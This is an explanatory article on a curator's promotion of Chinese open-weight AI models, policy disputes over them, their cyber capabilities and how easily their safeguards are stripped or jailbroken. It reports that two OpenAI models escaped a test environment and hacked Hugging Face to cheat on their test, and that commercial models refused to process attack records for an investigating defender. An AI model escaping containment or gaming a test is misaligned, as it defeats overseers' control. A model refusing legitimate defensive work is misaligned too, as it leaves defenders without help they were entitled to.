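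Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed, and Dunivin's data can't separate price, performance and access even for researchers. Together, the causes would probably have brought Qwen and DeepSeek to Western developers without Khaliq. He is more likely to have helped a good model from a little-known laboratory that had no front-page coverage and few followers.

### What would a direct test need?

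The simplest test would compare a model's downloads before and after Khaliq posted about it. Much of the data already exists, because Lambert and Brand have recorded daily download totals for public models since July 2025. For each model he shared, a researcher would find one he didn't share that came out at about the same time, had a similar size, purpose and licence, and came from a developer with a similar following. The researcher would then subtract the unshared model's change in downloads from the shared model's change.

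Download comparisons need to account for model size in particular, because small models get far more downloads than large ones. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric adjusts for size by dividing a model's downloads a set number of days after release by the tenth-highest figure for models of similar size at the same age. A score of 2 at 30 days means the model's downloads were twice the tenth-highest figure.

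Khaliq's habits would make the comparison difficult. If he posts about models as quickly as he used to post about papers, the time between a model's release and his post will be so short that the researcher would need hourly figures. He may also share so many of the big Chinese releases that few similar ones are left to compare them with. The test would then have to rely on smaller developers, and its result might not hold for DeepSeek or Qwen.

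A randomised delay would solve both problems. Khaliq could list new releases and toss a coin to decide which to post at once and which to hold for a week. Any difference in first-week downloads between the two groups would then come from his posts or from chance. At his old rate of five papers a day, with half posted immediately, he would pass Branch and colleagues' figure of 330 posts in under five months. A test on models would take longer because notable models come out less often than papers and a few models dominate the download counts.

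To measure any effect in the West, Hugging Face would have to separate downloads by country and exclude automated ones. It could also count how many visitors reached a model's page from his posts. The researcher should track downloads for several months, because a brief jump may only mean that people downloaded the model a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

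## What is disputed about Chinese open-weight models, and where do his posts fit?

Critics of Chinese open-weight models fear that Western companies will come to depend on them and that criminals will use them for cyberattacks. Defenders answer that a company can run such a model on its own machines without the developer's help, and that American labs could compete by releasing more open models of their own. Khaliq's known posts on DeepSeek and Kimi report releases without discussing these arguments.

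### Will Western companies become dependent?

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, called American companies' use of Chinese models a security risk. In a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, they compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to trace, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

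Evidence from the companies they investigated only partly supports this comparison. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. That is a real burden, but phone companies needed years to remove Huawei's equipment.

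Both companies told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that running models there substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Airbnb's copy of Qwen would also keep working if Alibaba went out of business, whereas a phone company relies on its equipment maker for parts and updates.

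Access to future versions is a better reason to worry. The chairs note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep the version it had downloaded, but as that version aged it would have to pay, switch to another developer or fall behind.

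The risks of using a Chinese model depend largely on how a company gets it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), points out that many people use Chinese developers' own apps and paid services instead of running the weights themselves. The developer controls those users' data, which may end up in China. Huawei has sold DeepSeek through its cloud service in South Africa, which could tie a customer to Huawei even though the model is free. Download counts don't show which of these situations applies, so they are a poor measure of dependence.

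The chairs also describe open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and say that state funds and subsidised computing help leading developers carry heavy losses. Meinhardt and colleagues, writing a year earlier, found that government support had mostly consisted of incentives rather than direct subsidies for open-weight developers, and that DeepSeek seemed to have succeeded with little or no direct state help. Both accounts could be right, because companies may have begun releasing weights to win credibility and customers, and Beijing may have backed the practice once it worked.

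The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has a different concern. According to The News, it argues that China has a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" because using AI in factories and logistics produces data that developers can use to improve their models. This happens mainly inside China. A Western company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't send Alibaba such data, though it may help in other ways, such as by publishing an improved version of the model.

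### Did Chinese labs copy their way to the front?

Moolenaar and Garbarino argue that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American models. They cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers collecting American models' answers in bulk and training their own models on them, a practice called distillation. According to the investigations, the developers used fake accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from. If most of the progress came from distillation, tighter control of accounts would slow Chinese labs a great deal.

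Some well-placed people doubt that distillation explains so much. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't think the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 could "be explained away by distillation", as Lawfare reports. His view carries some weight because OpenAI would gain from blaming copying. But it concerns only one model, and it doesn't contradict the federal findings, since a lab can break a rival's rules and also be good at research.

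### Would a ban help?

The chairs make 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring an "AI bill of materials" that records which models a product contains, and building an American open-weight programme. A bill of materials would directly address the problem of renamed models and would be useful whichever country a model came from.

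The chairs also concede that American developers have not yet matched the Chinese models' mix of price, performance and flexibility. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, agrees but blames the American labs. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told CNBC Chinese labs build openly on each other's work while the big American ones are "building in silos". He also said he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese labs led at the frontier by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

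Delangue's company makes its money by hosting open models, as Stan notes, so he has an obvious reason to favour openness. The download figures he cites also don't test his explanation. American labs may trail in open-weight downloads because they prefer to sell access to their best models, even if their researchers talk freely to each other.

Williams (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She argues that the United States bet on leading through frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If so, banning Chinese models without a replacement would leave companies with higher bills or weaker tools. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones,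 according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Political content is another reason for caution. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cites a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which many Chinese models repeated or failed to correct false pro-Chinese claims 60% of the time. This matters much more for a news chatbot than for a tool that sorts support tickets. Meinhardt and colleagues add that researchers have found the models' censorship fairly easy to remove, and that they know of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor (a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) in an advanced AI system. Access to the weights helps people test for such problems but doesn't guarantee they will find them.

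### How much do released weights help attackers?

A developer can fix or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Safeguards are also weaker once the weights are released. Some are separate programs that screen users' requests, and anyone running the model themselves can leave those out. Others come from training the model to refuse, which further training can undo. Moolenaar and Garbarino put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

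Safeguards on Chinese models have often been weak even before anyone removes them. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which found DeepSeek's models on average 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) than comparable American models. But in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI called the later Zhipu model's safeguards and security "mixed" and judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

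Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for each step towards an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack a computer. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

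The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores compare what the models are capable of, not what an ordinary user could get them to do.

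Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap in skill. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could build complete exploits by itself. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

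Anthropic would benefit if customers distrusted Zhipu, its competitor, but others agree with Anthropic about GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security firm, found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. The direct comparison of GLM-5.3's safeguards with Claude's relies more on Anthropic's own work.

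Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the trained refusals are part of the weights that people download.

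It is less clear whether the models' hacking abilities have led to more harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert saw this as weakening the case for a ban. But a month is a short time, and victims may not know which model an attacker used. The House chairs cite a case in late September and early October, when an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The case shows that criminals use these models, though the attacker might have succeeded with a different one.

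Even without a ban, the lag between closed and open-weight models has some value because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If the gap keeps shrinking, defenders will have less time for this work before attackers can download a model of similar ability.

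### What happened when Hugging Face needed a model?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Khaliq's employer, Hugging Face, using previously unknown software flaws, to cheat on the test they were taking. Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruders' activity with the help of an AI model. Commercial American models refused to process the records, which contained working attack code, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Delangue told CBS that the company had defended itself with an open model, according to Stan.

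The case is good evidence that safeguards can get in a defender's way at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence for Chinese models specifically, since an American open-weight model of similar ability would have done just as well. OpenAI and Anthropic also let registered organisations use their most capable hacking models, so a security team that had registered before an attack might not have met the same refusals. A small company that hasn't registered would still be better off with a model it can download. The breach also shows that keeping a model's weights private isn't enough to keep the model under control.

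None of this settles whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3 but accept that its abilities can also help defenders. A sudden release probably favours attackers at first, because defenders have to patch every vulnerable machine, while an attacker needs only one that they missed.

### What does a curator owe his readers?

In his known posts on Chinese models, Khaliq doesn't take a position on China, openness or the risks of released weights. His choice of models isn't a reliable guide to his views, since he has professional reasons to share popular releases on Hugging Face. Delangue's opinions are no guide either, because an employee may disagree with his chief executive.

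One complaint about short release posts is that they repeat a lab's claims but leave out its safety record. An early example is Qwen-14B, which Alibaba released in 2023. One critic wrote on Twitter that the company had published no ethical evaluation, no account of its data sources and no study of how people might misuse the model, and was disappointed that hardly anybody was talking about the omission. The criticism was aimed at Alibaba and the general silence, not at Khaliq, but a post with only a title, a link and a benchmark score adds to that kind of silence. Lack of space is a poor excuse, because the critic reported both Qwen's strong test results and the missing safety work in a few lines.

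Timing is a better one, because Khaliq used to post half his papers within a day of their appearance, and evaluations take longer. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. The labs' own safety reports can also be late. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek published a 12-page safety report on R1 only with a later, peer-reviewed paper, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, which has a section on safety tests, came out two and a half weeks after the model. Khaliq would often have had no evaluation to link to on launch day, but he could have said so or posted it when it came out.

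His defenders could also say that a curator's job is to report new work and leave evaluation to others. Government testers have staff, computers and sometimes early access to a model, and nobody sharing five papers a day could do their job. This division of labour works if the evaluations reach the people who need them. A developer who follows a post to a model page, tries the model in a browser and builds it into a product may never visit the testers' website.

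Developers have more to lose than the public does when Khaliq's posts omit safety warnings. A skilled criminal looking for a hacking model would have found GLM-5.3 without him, so a warning in his post would hardly have slowed an attack. But a developer choosing a model for a customer service chatbot would want to know that DeepSeek's models had been much easier to jailbreak than American ones, and might well choose another or add a filter.

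Weissburg and colleagues, who found higher citation counts for papers that Khaliq shared, ask curators like him to "uphold the journalistic standard" by showing a variety of topics, authors and institutions. They also trust curators to acknowledge and manage any commercial interests. They don't ask for safety checks, and variety alone would not have helped with Qwen-14B, since a varied feed can still repeat each lab's claims uncritically.

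Journalists ordinarily say who made a claim and whether anyone else has checked it, which is more useful. "DeepSeek reports that its model beats GPT-4o; no outside safety tests yet" would fit easily in a post on X. Posts about American releases should do the same, because Khaliq passed on Microsoft's claims for its Phi model just as briefly.
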